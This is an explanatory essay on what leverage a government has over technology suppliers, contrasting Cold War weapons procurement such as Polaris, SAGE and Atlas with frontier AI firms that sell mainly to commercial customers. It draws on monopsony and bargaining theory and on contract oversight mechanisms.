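# Sole Buyer or Minor Customer: What Leverage a Government Has over Technology Firms

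## Two ways a government can deal with a technology firm

Governments rely on private firms for much of the technology they use, above all in defense. A government that buys from a firm often has the leverage to get more from it than the goods, and how much more depends a good deal on who else is buying. For much of the Cold War, the US government was the only lawful domestic buyer of combat aircraft, missiles and military systems such as SAGE, a computer network for air defense. The companies that now develop the most capable artificial intelligence sell mainly to businesses and consumers, and the US government is one small customer among many.

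Procurement is government purchasing under contract, together with the rules that govern it. *The Air Force and Contract Management, 1961-1965* (Morgan, 1966), an official Air Force history, separates negotiating and awarding a contract from the later work of officials in the field, who see that the firm does what it promised. This later work matters more for oversight because it brings government staff into the firm. How far a seller may restrict the government's use of a product depends on the purchasing route, the type of contract and the terms the two sides negotiate, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

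A prime contractor is a firm that contracts directly with the government and buys from other firms, called subcontractors. In large weapons programs, the prime contractor is usually the company the public associates with the weapon.

### A missile with one lawful buyer

Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, is an example of the older relationship. Lockheed was the prime contractor, and the Navy created the Special Projects Office in 1955 to run the program. The two shared the job of making the parts work as one system. *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968* (Poole, 2013), a volume of the US Department of Defense's own history of weapons buying, describes a steering group in which naval officers, government scientists and the major contractors met regularly to review design and technical progress. The admiral in charge required his staff to attend the contractors'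 parties and encouraged them to entertain contractors at home.

The form of payment brought the two sides even closer. Under the major Polaris contracts, the Navy reimbursed a firm's allowable costs and added a fee fixed in advance. The contract required the firm to give its best efforts for twelve months, but not to finish a set piece of work. A buyer on those terms has an obvious reason to examine the seller's hours and accounts, since it is paying the seller's costs.

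Much of that examining went on inside the factory. Morgan describes Air Force offices in contractors' plants and teams of auditors, engineers, price analysts, quality specialists and military lawyers who checked performance against the contract. The Navy had full-time staff doing the same kind of work at the plants it oversaw.

The terms fit some programs less neatly. For Minuteman, the Air Force's land-based missile, the government hired separate firms for the engines, guidance system and reentry vehicle, and Boeing put the missile together. Poole therefore calls Boeing "not a prime contractor in the normal sense." Boeing still had a similarly close relationship with the government. It assembled the missiles at a plant on an Air Force base in Utah, according to the National Park Service's *Developing the Minuteman I*.

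This relationship is distinctive because the firm has no other customers for the same product. An aircraft maker that loses one airline can try another, but a firm that had built a nuclear missile for the US government could not lawfully offer it to any other domestic customer.

### A model with many buyers

A frontier AI firm, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is a trained program that can answer questions, write software or analyze documents on request. The US government's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public tests (quoted in ITPro's *Three things you need to know about the US National Security Memorandum*). This definition is relative, so a firm can drop out of the category if its rivals' models improve and its own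 do not.

Such a firm develops its model largely with private money and then sells access to it. The customer usually pays to send requests to a model that runs on the AI firm's or a cloud provider's computers, without receiving a machine or a copy of the program. It also accepts the seller's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model. A government agency can subscribe in much the same way as a bank or a law firm. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) criticizes this arrangement because the government "rents access" to closed systems that it cannot fully control.

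The Pentagon buys from several of these firms at once, so it can to some extent play them off against one another. In July 2025 it brought in Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In May 2026 it announced agreements with seven technology companies to use their AI tools on classified networks (Valinsky, 2026, *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*).

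Firms can also choose their customers. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a study of what AI firms think of defense work, finds that the Pentagon is an attractive customer but "far from optimal." Its contracts are more trouble for firms and carry more risk than commercial ones, which limits the number of firms willing to give up commercial work for them. The study recommends that the Pentagon make itself more attractive, which the Navy probably did not need to do for Lockheed to work on Polaris.

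Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contrasted the defense industry with frontier AI in a commentary on the 2024 memorandum (CNAS, *Noteworthy*, 2024). In the defense industry, he wrote, the government is "the ultimate client for a few large firms." Frontier AI firms govern themselves, and although their product matters for national security, they sell it mostly to other private companies and to foreign governments.

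The government's dealings with AI firms can involve more than a plain subscription. Drawing on records it sued to obtain, the news site The Intercept describes the relationship between the military and four AI firms as "intimate" (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Some models also reach the government inside a prime contractor's software, and an analysis in Lawfare points out that an AI company in that position has different leverage from one with its own Pentagon contract. The two relationships may therefore differ more in who pays for development and who else wants to buy than in how closely officials and engineers work together.

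### Leverage, and four things to use it for

Leverage is the ability to get a firm to do what it would otherwise refuse, by making refusal worse for the firm than agreement. Cooperation alone does not prove leverage. The 2024 memorandum, for example, directed the Commerce Department to lead voluntary testing of frontier models before their release. A firm may take part because it values the government's expertise or wants a better reputation, in which case the government has not forced it to do anything.

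A firm that refuses a government's demands can face different consequences. The mildest is losing a sale because the government dislikes the firm's terms and buys from someone else. Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) likens this to "a normal day at the procurement office." The essay contrasts it with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials also threatened the firm's business with other government contractors and raised the prospect of legal compulsion. Such measures can make refusal harmful to a firm even when the government is a small customer, while a large customer may need no leverage beyond its purchases.

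What the government is asking for also matters. It repeatedly seeks four things from technology firms: supply on its own terms, information, security against theft, and influence over how the technology is developed and how fast.

Supply on the government's own terms means that it gets the product it wants, when it needs it and for the uses it chooses. When the Navy wanted a longer-range Polaris missile, Lockheed developed one. With AI, the argument is mostly about use, because the model already exists and the seller's policy may forbid some of the uses the military intends. The Pentagon described the agreements of May 2026 as covering "lawful operational use," which sets the limit by law rather than by the firm's own rules.

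Information means knowing what a firm has built, what the product can do and how it might fail. An auditor in a missile plant gathers information about costs and progress, while testing an AI model before its release provides a different kind. Jake Sullivan (2024), then President Biden's national security adviser, listed such tests among the government's goals in a speech introducing the memorandum. A government may want this information even about products it does not intend to buy, because other people will use them.

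Sullivan also said in his speech that rivals had used theft and espionage "again and again." Security against theft means keeping designs, and for AI the trained model itself, away from foreign governments and criminals. In the missile plants, industrial security was part of the contract officials' work. For AI, the memorandum made threats to the industry a top intelligence priority and directed agencies to give developers timely warnings and advice, which a firm can decline.

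The last aim, influence over development and its pace, is probably the hardest to secure from outside. On Polaris, the Navy put speed first and accepted shortfalls in performance. Poole reports that for the successor missile, Poseidon, the Navy offered the largest contract incentives for technical performance, smaller ones for keeping to schedule and the smallest for holding down costs. It could thus redirect the engineers' work by changing what it paid for. Chilukuri sees little such influence in AI, where private companies make "the overwhelming share of decisions" about investment and development.

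A lever that achieves one of these aims may fail to achieve the others. Suppose the Pentagon secures its supply with a contract that lets it use a model for every lawful purpose. It may still know nothing about the more capable model that the firm is training for release next year. A rule requiring the firm to improve its computer security protects against theft but does not slow the firm's work. Threatening to cancel the contract could work if the firm needs the money, but if the government carried out the threat, it would lose its supply, and the firm could continue the work for its other customers.

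The aims can also conflict. Sullivan wanted agencies to adopt the newest systems soon after they were developed, but he also wanted the systems tested before release. He argued that confidence in a system's safety speeds up adoption, which may be right over several years. In a given month, though, an office that wants the model now and an office that wants to finish testing it are likely to make different demands of the same firm. A claim that the government has leverage over a firm therefore needs to specify what the government wants from it.

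### The claim that contracts kept the state informed

The comparison matters beyond the price and terms of government purchases because it bears on a common account of how the American state kept watch over powerful technologies. Sullivan said that many of the technological leaps of the past eighty years came out of "public research, public funding, public procurement," and that the government played an early and critical part in shaping them. He said most recent progress in AI came about differently, although government agencies had paid for a large share of AI research in the twentieth century. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) goes further, claiming that the Pentagon historically built critical technologies itself or tightly controlled their production. Officials in charge of buying AI describe the present in similar terms. Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's AI chief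 in 2024, told an audience that the leading edge of AI was coming from private companies, "often with commercial or dual-use cases in mind" (The Washington Times, 2024).

Remarks like these lead easily to an argument about oversight. If the state used contracts to oversee strategic technology, it may fail to oversee technology that firms build without them. The argument is plausible but needs to be tested.

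The historical premise is weaker than it sounds. Paying for research, funding a company and buying a finished weapon are different relationships, and they may not give officials the same view of the work. Sullivan's examples include nuclear physics, space exploration, personal computing and the Internet. The government helped start personal computing and the Internet, but both then gained customers all over the world. Helping to start a technology evidently doesn't guarantee lasting supervision of it.

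The government also had sources of information other than contracts. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that effective American controls on technology exports have depended for half a century on industry executives who spoke frankly to the government, and that in the Cold War the task forces of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, gave these conversations a formal setting. This counts against the claim, though perhaps not heavily. Executives may have been frank partly because their companies relied on government orders, in which case the government's purchases still helped it get information.

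Frontier AI firms do hold government contracts, but the access those contracts give officials matters. Permission to use a finished model does not by itself allow officials to examine the next one during its training or inspect the building where the firm keeps it. A state that buys nothing from a firm can still pass laws that bind it.

Evidence could settle much of this. The claim gains support if the government had rights to audit and inspect firms only while it was buying from them. It loses support if laws gave officials the same rights whether or not a firm sold to the state, or if the government missed important things in plants where it was the only customer and had its own staff on site.

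## What gives a buyer power over a seller

A customer can have power over a seller for several reasons, including being its only customer. Economists have mostly studied how powerful buyers affect prices. Noll (2004) writes in *"Buyer Power" and Economic Policy* that a buyer has market power if it can force sellers to accept less than they would get in a competitive market. Such a buyer need not be the only one, and Noll's examples include A&P, an American grocery chain that lost a government antitrust suit.

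Monopsony, a market with one buyer and many sellers, is the simplest case to analyze. The British economist Joan Robinson introduced the word in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). She credited the Cambridge classicist B. L. Hallward with coining it, according to Thornton's *Retrospectives* (2004).

### The price a sole buyer pays

In her chapter *Monopsony* (1969 edition), Robinson starts from the principle that a buyer keeps buying until one more unit costs as much as it is worth. For one buyer among many, that cost is the market price. For a sole buyer it is usually higher, because sellers need a higher price to produce more and the buyer must pay that price on every unit, not only the last.

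How much higher depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises by 1 percent. The sole buyer stops buying at the point where:

value of the last unit = price × (1 + 1 / elasticity of supply)

Suppose each unit is worth 150 to the buyer and the elasticity is 2. The part in brackets comes to 1.5, so the buyer pays 100. If sellers offer 100 units at that price, the buyer has to raise the price by about half a percent, to 100.50, to get one more. It then pays 100.50 for the extra unit and another 50 in total for the first 100. The extra unit therefore adds about 150 to the bill, which is what it is worth to the buyer, and any further unit would add more.

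If several buyers valued the product equally and competed for it, they would bid the price up to 150, and sellers would supply 225 units. The sole buyer therefore gets its low price by ordering fewer than half as many. A defense ministry that wants a lot of missiles quickly can make little use of this power.

A sole buyer may also have no power over the price. Robinson points out that if sellers can expand output at a constant cost, even very large purchases do not change the price. A sole buyer's power is greatest when sellers respond little to price, for example because they have already built plants that have no other use. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, the buyer in the example would pay only 50.

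### Bargaining when sellers are few

Weapons buying fits this theory poorly because the sellers are few and large, and buyer and seller negotiate the price together with the design, schedule and auditing. Nuclear-powered aircraft carriers are an extreme case. The US Navy is the only domestic buyer, and Huntington Ingalls Industries is the only builder. Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly.

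The mathematician John Nash analyzed such markets as a bargaining problem. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumes two rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences completely. He measures each side's gain from the position it would be in with no deal. He then sets three conditions for a reasonable agreement:

- The bargainers do not settle for a deal if another would leave both better off.
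- If their positions are exactly alike, they gain equally.
- Taking away options that they would not have chosen does not change what they choose.

The only agreement that meets all three conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two bargainers' gains over having no deal. If they can pay each other, and each values money in proportion to the amount, their gains are equal.

Suppose a radar is worth $200 million to a government and costs a firm $100 million to build. If neither side has an alternative, they split the $100 million gain equally by setting the price at $150 million. If the firm could earn $40 million by putting the same engineers on commercial work, only $60 million of the gain depends on the deal. The firm gets its $40 million plus half of the rest, and the price rises to $170 million. If the firm has no alternative but the government can buy an equally good radar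 from a rival for $140 million, the government gets the $60 million it would gain from the rival's radar plus half of the remaining $40 million, and the price falls to $120 million. The price of the same radar varies by $50 million because of what each side could do without the other.

Some alternatives may not count in this way. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) complain in *An outside option experiment* that economists often put outside options into Nash's formula naively. They predict that an outside option changes the deal only if the bargainer would really take it, and this prediction did well against the conventional one in an experiment. The radar firm makes $50 million if the two sides share the whole gain, so it would not leave for commercial work worth $40 million. On this view, the price stays at $150 million. If the commercial work were worth $60 million, the government would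 have to pay $160 million to keep the firm.

The choice between the two calculations depends on what pushes the bargainers to settle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied bargainers who take turns making offers and have a reason to settle, either because they lose by waiting or because the talks might break down. As that pressure becomes very slight, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, provided that the analyst has chosen the no-deal position properly. In a weapons negotiation, delay leaves the government without its weapon and the firm paying idle engineers. The side that can tolerate delay longer should get better terms.

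Writers on defense disagree about how much power the Pentagon has in such negotiations. Acquisition Talk's *Does the DOD have monopsony power in defense markets?* (2019) quotes First Lieutenant David Day, who argues that the Pentagon cannot fully use a sole buyer's power over price. Day writes that when firms team up, they effectively hide each firm's cost of producing the weapon. A buyer has trouble bargaining over costs it does not know, which is one reason to want auditors in the plant.

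Carril and Duggan, who studied mergers among defense firms, attribute more power to the government. They found no evidence that the mergers significantly raised the cost of large weapon systems, and they infer that the government's power as a buyer kept the merged firms from raising prices. The inference is reasonable, but the mergers could also have lowered the firms' costs. They also found that as the industry became more concentrated, contracts shifted from fixed prices toward reimbursing costs, so the firms may have gained safer terms even without higher prices.

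### Power as the other side's dependence

Much of what a government wants from a technology firm, such as a look at an unfinished product, has no obvious price. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) gives an account of power that covers such demands. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and holds that this power equals B's dependence on A. B is more dependent the more it wants what A can provide, and less dependent if it can easily get the same thing elsewhere. A home builder, for example, depends on a lender more if he badly wants the house and less if other lenders would fund it.

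A buyer has power only in relation to a particular seller, so calling a government powerful means little without saying over which firm. This power can go unnoticed for years, because it shows only when the government demands something the firm would rather refuse.

In Emerson's account, power that comes from one exchange can extend to other matters. A firm that needs the government's orders may let officials inspect a laboratory that has nothing to do with those orders. A purchase could therefore, in principle, lead to oversight of things the government does not buy.

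He also argues that two parties who depend on each other equally still have power over each other. The Navy and its only carrier builder can each do the other great harm, so each may go a long way to satisfy the other.

A firm that depends too heavily on a government can try to make the relationship more equal in four ways. It can place less value on government work, look for other customers, make the government value it more, or join with its rivals so that officials cannot turn to them instead. Emerson distinguishes these changes from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its own values so that meeting a demand hurts less. A firm might do this by rewriting its usage policy to allow something it had forbidden. That would end the immediate dispute, but the firm would depend on the government as much as before and could expect further demands.

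### Investment that only one customer can use

Dependence can also grow after the two sides sign a contract. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 for running it. Another publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands. If the owner moved it, it would be worth $1,000 a day.

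Once the press is in place, the publisher can plead poor business and insist on a lower rate. The owner does better to accept anything above $3,500 a day than to switch publishers, and so could lose as much as $2,000 a day. With no second publisher, the owner would accept anything above $2,500, which covers the running costs and the $1,000 the press could earn elsewhere, and could lose as much as $3,000 a day.

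Even if there were many possible customers and suppliers at the start, an investment that suits only one customer can leave a firm facing a monopsonist. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A firm that builds a missile plant, for example, can recover little of its cost from anyone but the government.

The seller can also hold up the buyer. If the publisher runs a newspaper and has no other press, missing an edition would be expensive, so the press's owner can demand more than $5,500 by claiming breakdowns or high maintenance costs. A contract gives only partial protection, because the owner's threat to withdraw the press may succeed before a court can act. A government halfway through a missile program is in a similar position if a new contractor would need years to catch up.

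Firms invest less in equipment that only one customer can use unless they have some protection. One option is for the customer to own the equipment. Klein and colleagues note that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait longer, generally do not. The two sides can also sign a long-term contract, or each can rely on the other's wish for future business. On Polaris, the Navy took much of this risk off Lockheed by reimbursing its costs.

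An AI firm faces less of this risk when it builds a data center, because the same computers can serve banks and hospitals. If it adapts a model for classified networks at its own expense, its position is closer to the press owner's.

### Only buyer, largest customer or hardest to replace

A government may be the only buyer of a product, the source of most of a firm's revenue, or a customer the firm could not replace. It can be any one of these without being the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

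A large manufacturer might get 2 percent of its revenue from a missile part that only the government buys. The government is a monopsonist for the part, yet the manufacturer could close the production line without much harm. An office-cleaning company might earn 90 percent of its revenue in federal buildings but be able to find other offices to clean within a few months. A specialized engineering firm might get only a third of its revenue from the government but go bankrupt without that business, because nobody else wants the work and the firm has loans to repay.

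Of these firms, the engineering firm depends most on the government, even though the government is not its largest source of revenue and may not be the only buyer of each of its products. People probably rely on shares of revenue because they are easy to find in company accounts. A better measure of dependence is the profit a firm would still lose if the government stopped buying and the firm did its best to find other work for its staff and equipment.

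### What refusing costs a firm

A simplified model with invented numbers can bring these points together. In the model, a firm complies with a government's demand when complying costs less than refusing. The cost of refusing consists of lost sales to the government, lost business with others that the government can disrupt, and legal penalties.

Suppose two firms each earn a profit of 100 a year, and a government makes a demand that would cost each of them 5. Firm A earns 90 of its profit from the government and cannot replace it. It complies because refusing would cost it 90. Firm B earns only 1 from the government, much like an AI firm for which the state is a minor customer. It would rather lose 1 than 5, so it refuses.

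Firm B would still agree to a demand that cost it less than 1, which might include answering a questionnaire or letting officials try a finished product. A small customer can therefore win small concessions through its purchases alone. But Firm B would refuse to delay its next product by six months, because the delay would cost it more than 1.

In the argument so far, the government can do nothing worse than stop buying. Nash's 1950 paper makes a similar assumption, that neither bargainer can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to situations where threats can play a role.

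Suppose that refusal also endangers 8 of B's profit from other customers, for example because the government could tell its contractors to stop using B's product. Refusing now costs 1 + 8 = 9, so B complies, even though the government buys no more from it than before. But if B expects to challenge the penalty in court and thinks the courts will block it half the time, its expected loss from other customers falls to 4. Refusing then costs 1 + 4 = 5, the same as complying, and B is indifferent.

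| Case | Lost government business | Expected loss of other business | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | 0 | 90 | 5 | Complies |
| Firm B, government only stops buying | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | Refuses |
| Firm B, other business also in danger | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 | Complies |
| Firm B, courts block the penalty half the time | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |

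The size of the demand affects how much the courts matter. If complying cost B only 3, it would give in whenever it saw more than a one-in-four chance that the penalty would stand. Delay also makes B more likely to comply. Suppose B would lose 2 of the 8 while waiting for a ruling, even if it won. Refusing would then cost 1, plus 2, plus half of the remaining 6, for a total of 6. B would comply despite having an even chance of winning in court.

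Other changes make refusal more likely. If Firm B believed that giving in would bring a second demand of the same size, complying would cost 10 and refusing 9, so it would refuse even without help from the courts. Firm A's compliance depends on the assumption that it cannot replace the government's business. If it could quickly earn 87 of the lost 90 from new customers, it would also refuse, because refusing would cost it only 3.

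### What carrying out the threat costs the government

A government's threat to drop a supplier is credible only if losing the supplier would hurt the government less than accepting the supplier's terms. Suppose supplier B's usage policy rules out uses worth 2 to the government, and the best rival model is worth 6 less to the government than B's. The government would be better off accepting the policy, and if B knows this, it can ignore the threat. Once a rival releases a model worth only 1 less than B's, B has to take the threat seriously.

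Disrupting B's other business can also hurt the government, because some of the contractors that would have to give up B's product may be doing work the government needs. If the government loses 3 from their difficulties, it loses 4 in total by carrying out the threat, even with the better rival available. That is again more than the 2 it would lose by accepting B's policy.

Firm A may be harder to threaten than its dependence suggests. If it is the only maker of a weapon the government cannot do without, officials may be unable to stop buying from it. Firm A could then resist demands that it would have to accept if the government had another supplier. Finding out whether captive firms did this requires historical evidence.

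A government that deals with many firms has a reason to carry out a threat even at a loss, since the other firms are watching. Officials who have made the threat in public may also find it embarrassing to back down. A firm that looks only at the losses in its own case could therefore wrongly conclude that the government is bluffing. Nash avoids this problem by assuming that each side knows the other's preferences. Without that knowledge, each side may wait for the other to give way, and both may suffer a break that neither wanted.

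### Firms that refuse on principle

Some firms refuse demands even when accepting them looks cheaper. One reason, which fits fairly easily into the model, is fear of losing staff. If B expects engineers to resign over a demand, and replacing them would cost 6, the total cost of complying is 11. B then refuses even with 8 of its other profit at risk. An outsider can partly check this explanation by looking at whether employees left after similar decisions. Refusing may also win customers who approve of the firm's stand. If they brought in 5 of new profit, the net cost of refusing would fall from 9 to 4, and B would refuse even if nobody had threatened to resign.

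A firm's principles are harder to model. Suppose we count breaking its own rule as a cost of 20 to the firm, and the firm then gives up 30 to keep the rule. We could simply raise the figure. Because we can adjust the figure to explain any refusal afterward, the model cannot predict when a firm will refuse.

How a firm behaves as the penalty changes can help show whether it is protecting its profits or acting on principle. A firm protecting its profits should become more willing to compromise as the danger to its business grows, and less willing after a court blocks the penalty. A firm acting on principle should keep roughly the same position, at least until its survival is in doubt. The test is imperfect because a firm that cares only about profit has a good reason to claim a principle. Officials may stop pressing if they believe the firm will never give way.

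Governments can act on principle too. Officials may object to a private company deciding how the armed forces can use a product they have lawfully bought, even if the restriction has no practical effect at present. They may be willing to lose a good supplier over it. If the firm is just as determined, a heavier penalty does more damage to both sides without bringing them closer to an agreement.

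## How the sole buyer of weapons obtained oversight

In the 1950s, the US Air Force built a computer network called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) to direct the defense of North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to large computers, which tracked the aircraft and helped officers send interceptors after them. The Air Force was the only customer for the complete system. It also observed its suppliers' work closely, though it was not always able to do so because it was the only customer.

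### Who built SAGE and who paid

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to work on air defense for the government, and the laboratory describes SAGE, an air defense system, as the reason for its founding. The laboratory designed the system as a whole, IBM engineered and manufactured the computers, and Burroughs made the equipment that passed radar data to them. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, looked after the buildings, kept the master schedule and worked out the acceptance tests.

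Lincoln agreed to write the master programs, and the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, took on the larger job of programming the individual sites. RAND's programmers split off in 1956 as the System Development Corporation, with a $20 million contract to continue the work, according to MITRE, a nonprofit that Lincoln's engineers formed in 1958.

The Air Force paid for all of this and at first hardly negotiated over the price. In February 1952 the Secretary of the Air Force promised MIT whatever money it needed, according to *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986), a memoir by one of Lincoln's engineering managers.

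Lincoln chose which company would build the computer. Four senior Lincoln engineers visited IBM, Raytheon and two divisions of Remington Rand, and graded them on criteria including technical understanding, field service and the train journey from MIT. IBM scored 1,816 points, Remington Rand 1,374 and Raytheon 1,067. IBM started work in late 1952 as Lincoln's subcontractor. It became a prime contractor in September 1953, when the Air Force ordered two prototypes, and won its first production contract in February 1954.

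### Who decided the design

Air Defense Command, the part of the Air Force that would use SAGE, decided what it wanted the system to do, but Lincoln had a large say in judging what was possible. McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, an official history written for the command, gives an example from 1953. The command wanted to put three linked computers at one site in each region. Lincoln replied that the switching equipment would delay the program by at least a year, and the command settled for two computers.

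Engineers from Lincoln and IBM worked out the computer's details in joint committees. They held their early meetings in Hartford, Connecticut, about halfway between the two organizations, so neither would seem to be in charge. IBM did not always welcome the supervision. When Jay Forrester, who ran Lincoln's computer division, questioned an IBM factory manager closely about production, the manager told him to run his university and leave the factory alone.

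Once a committee had agreed on part of the design, Lincoln wrote a "technical information release" containing the specification, the reasons for it and a recommendation. Lincoln then collected signatures from everyone who could block the design, including Air Force officers and people at the other contractors. Forrester also had to sign before the document went to the Air Force, which could then instruct the contractors to act on it.

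The Air Force did not put one of its own people in charge of the design. Jacobs writes that it lacked the technical ability to monitor the design, let alone start one. He promised the colonel who led the Air Force's unit at Lincoln a veto over the laboratory's work, but not the power to direct it. Jacobs invented much of this procedure, so his account may flatter it. Still, it explains why the Air Force relied on a laboratory to supervise a manufacturer when it was paying both.

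Even Forrester could not impose every technical demand. He once called for long aging tests because he feared silver on the circuit boards might spread and cause short circuits. IBM objected that the tests would wreck the schedule and had its own engineers study the risk. They found no problem, and Forrester dropped the demand.

### What the Air Force saw, and how it set the pace

The Air Force opened a project office in New York in 1954, and contractors reported there every month. Western Electric also held meetings where each contractor described its progress, and the results led to changes in the contracts. Lincoln sent engineers to live near IBM's plant and watch the work.

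The reports included technical details that an ordinary customer waiting for a late delivery would probably not hear. By the end of 1955, McMullen writes, the Air Force knew that Burroughs had missed its first deliveries of the radar equipment and that the simpler version had grown from a planned 800 vacuum tubes to 3,300.

The Air Force also controlled how fast the system grew. In late 1955 it limited IBM's deliveries to one computer every two months, mainly to reduce the money at risk if the design failed. The next year it asked the main contractors to choose between two schedules. Lincoln, IBM and Burroughs preferred the faster one, Western Electric the slower one, and RAND could accept either. The Air Force chose the faster schedule in December 1956, then replaced it a month later with a compromise that delayed completion by six months.

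IBM could not sell the computers elsewhere, so its factory built them at the speed the Air Force ordered. This gave the Air Force strong influence over the pace of a technology, but only for one product, and it used that influence mostly to manage its budget.

The Air Force had much less power over the telephone bill. SAGE needed so many lines that officials expected to pay $200 million or more a year, and in 1956 the staff of a congressional committee accused the Air Force of not pressing hard enough for lower rates. An Air Force general explained that federal and state regulators set the rates and that another agency was supposed to represent the government before them. After the Air Force wrote to AT&T, which owned the Bell system, the company asked the federal regulator to approve a lower rate for bulk users. By 1957 the regulator had agreed and the estimate was down to about $148 million.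 The Air Force was an enormous customer, but AT&T also sold the service to broadcasters and other customers, and the two could not set prices without regulators' approval.

### IBM's other customers

Nobody seems to have a firm figure for the cost of SAGE. *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), from the Computer Museum History Center, puts it at $8 billion in 1964 dollars. *History of Computing #1*, from Dr. Dobb's, gives a range of $8 billion to $12 billion and says that the total is still classified. In early 1954 the Air Force expected to pay $11.8 million for each pair of computers and $1.128 billion for 46 centers. The later estimates may include radars, communications and other items that the 1954 figures left out.

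The figures for IBM's share are also hard to reconcile. IBM's own history of the project counts 56 computers at $30 million each, or $1.68 billion in total. Minnesota Computing History's *IBM in the Computer Era* says that IBM earned $500 million from SAGE. That is about $9 million per computer, much closer to the Air Force's early estimate of $6.3 million. The $30 million may include work by other firms, and $500 million looks like the safer figure for IBM's revenue.

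IBM also says that SAGE brought in 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. Noble writes in *IBM Research Center* that Air Force contracts, including work on the B-52 bomber, brought in more than half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing over the 1950s. Both figures cover only computers. IBM was still a punched-card company in those years, leasing machines to businesses that used them for accounts and records.

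The Air Force was the only buyer of the SAGE computer and the main customer of IBM's young computer business, but IBM as a whole could have survived without the contract. Still, its president, Thomas Watson Jr., recalled working harder for the contract than for any other sale in his life. IBM depended on the Air Force for more than revenue, because the contract also gave it the chance to learn from what History of Computer Communications calls the most advanced computer development laboratory in the world.

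IBM soon used what it had learned in products for other customers. The IBM 704, a computer it sold to scientific and business users, had the same kind of magnetic-core memory as SAGE. Forrester could hold up the SAGE design by refusing to sign, but he had no such power over the 704 because it was IBM's own product. By the end of the decade IBM had announced the 1401, a business computer that eventually reached more than 10,000 installations.

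Officials could still learn much about the wider field from the projects they paid for. *Funding a Revolution* (National Research Council, 1999) estimates that the government provided roughly three-quarters of the early computer field's funding. Because that share was so large, a firm would have struggled to make a major advance without officials hearing about it, even if they had no right to inspect its commercial products.

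### Government managers inside the Atlas program

The Air Force faced the same shortage of expertise with Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile. In 1954 it put Brigadier General Bernard Schriever in charge of the program, and he opened an office near Los Angeles. Convair, an aircraft company, had worked on the missile for years and expected to manage the whole program, as it would have done with a bomber. Schriever gave Convair the missile's structure and final assembly and kept overall management himself.

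Schriever hired a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to do the systems engineering, which meant making sure the engines, guidance and structure would work together. Its engineers sat with Air Force officers and gave technical direction to the other contractors. The Air Force barred the company from making hardware for the program so it would have no reason to favor its own products. Schriever also held a monthly review, known as Black Saturday, at which managers had to report their worst problems.

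A right to see Convair's drawings would have been of little use to an officer who could not spot errors in them. Ramo-Wooldridge supplied people who could, as Lincoln had done for SAGE. In both cases the Air Force had to pay for the expertise separately from the product.

The Air Force also paid for a second source of many important parts. In 1955 it hired the Martin company to develop a second missile, Titan, mainly as insurance against technical failure, but this also improved Schriever's bargaining position. The Air Force had to finance the alternative itself because no commercial market would produce one.

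### Specifications, payments and inspectors

The government's most basic right in a weapons contract is to hold the firm to a specification, which states what the product must do and usually how the firm will prove that it does. If the product fails its acceptance tests, the government can refuse it or insist on repairs. Officials get new information from the tests, not from the specification itself, because the firm has to show them the results.

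A contract can also tie payments to milestones. A firm might receive $10 million when its design passes a review, $15 million when a prototype completes its tests and $25 million on delivery. To be paid, the firm has to produce evidence that it has reached each milestone. If the prototype is late, officials will find out, although they may not learn why.

Another arrangement, the progress payment, covers part of the firm's costs as it incurs them. Under the standard terms, the government takes legal title to the unfinished work. If the firm goes bankrupt, any half-built missiles belong to the government, so the firm's other creditors cannot seize them.

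Resident inspectors give the government more complete information. A standard government contract for goods made to order lets officials inspect and test them during manufacture as well as on delivery. Inspectors in the plant offices that Morgan's Air Force history describes could therefore see a bad weld before another part covered it. The right covers work on the government's order, including work by subcontractors, but doesn't entitle the inspector to inspect a commercial customer's production line.

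### Finding out what the work costs

When the government pays a fixed price, the firm keeps any savings and bears any overrun, so officials have less need to know its costs. Under cost reimbursement, as on Polaris, the government pays only "allowable" costs, which must be reasonable, connected to the contract and permitted by the rules. Auditors can examine time sheets, payrolls, invoices and supporting records. In 1965, the Pentagon gave most of this auditing to one organization, the Defense Contract Audit Agency.

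An audit of weapons work can extend partly into a firm's other business, because the two may share costs. Suppose a factory makes both missiles and office machines and has $100 million of shared overhead, such as heating and management salaries. If the firm divides the overhead by hours of labor and missiles take 40 percent of the hours, the government pays $40 million. To check the bill, an auditor also needs to know the hours spent on office machines, but not the firm's plans for future machines.

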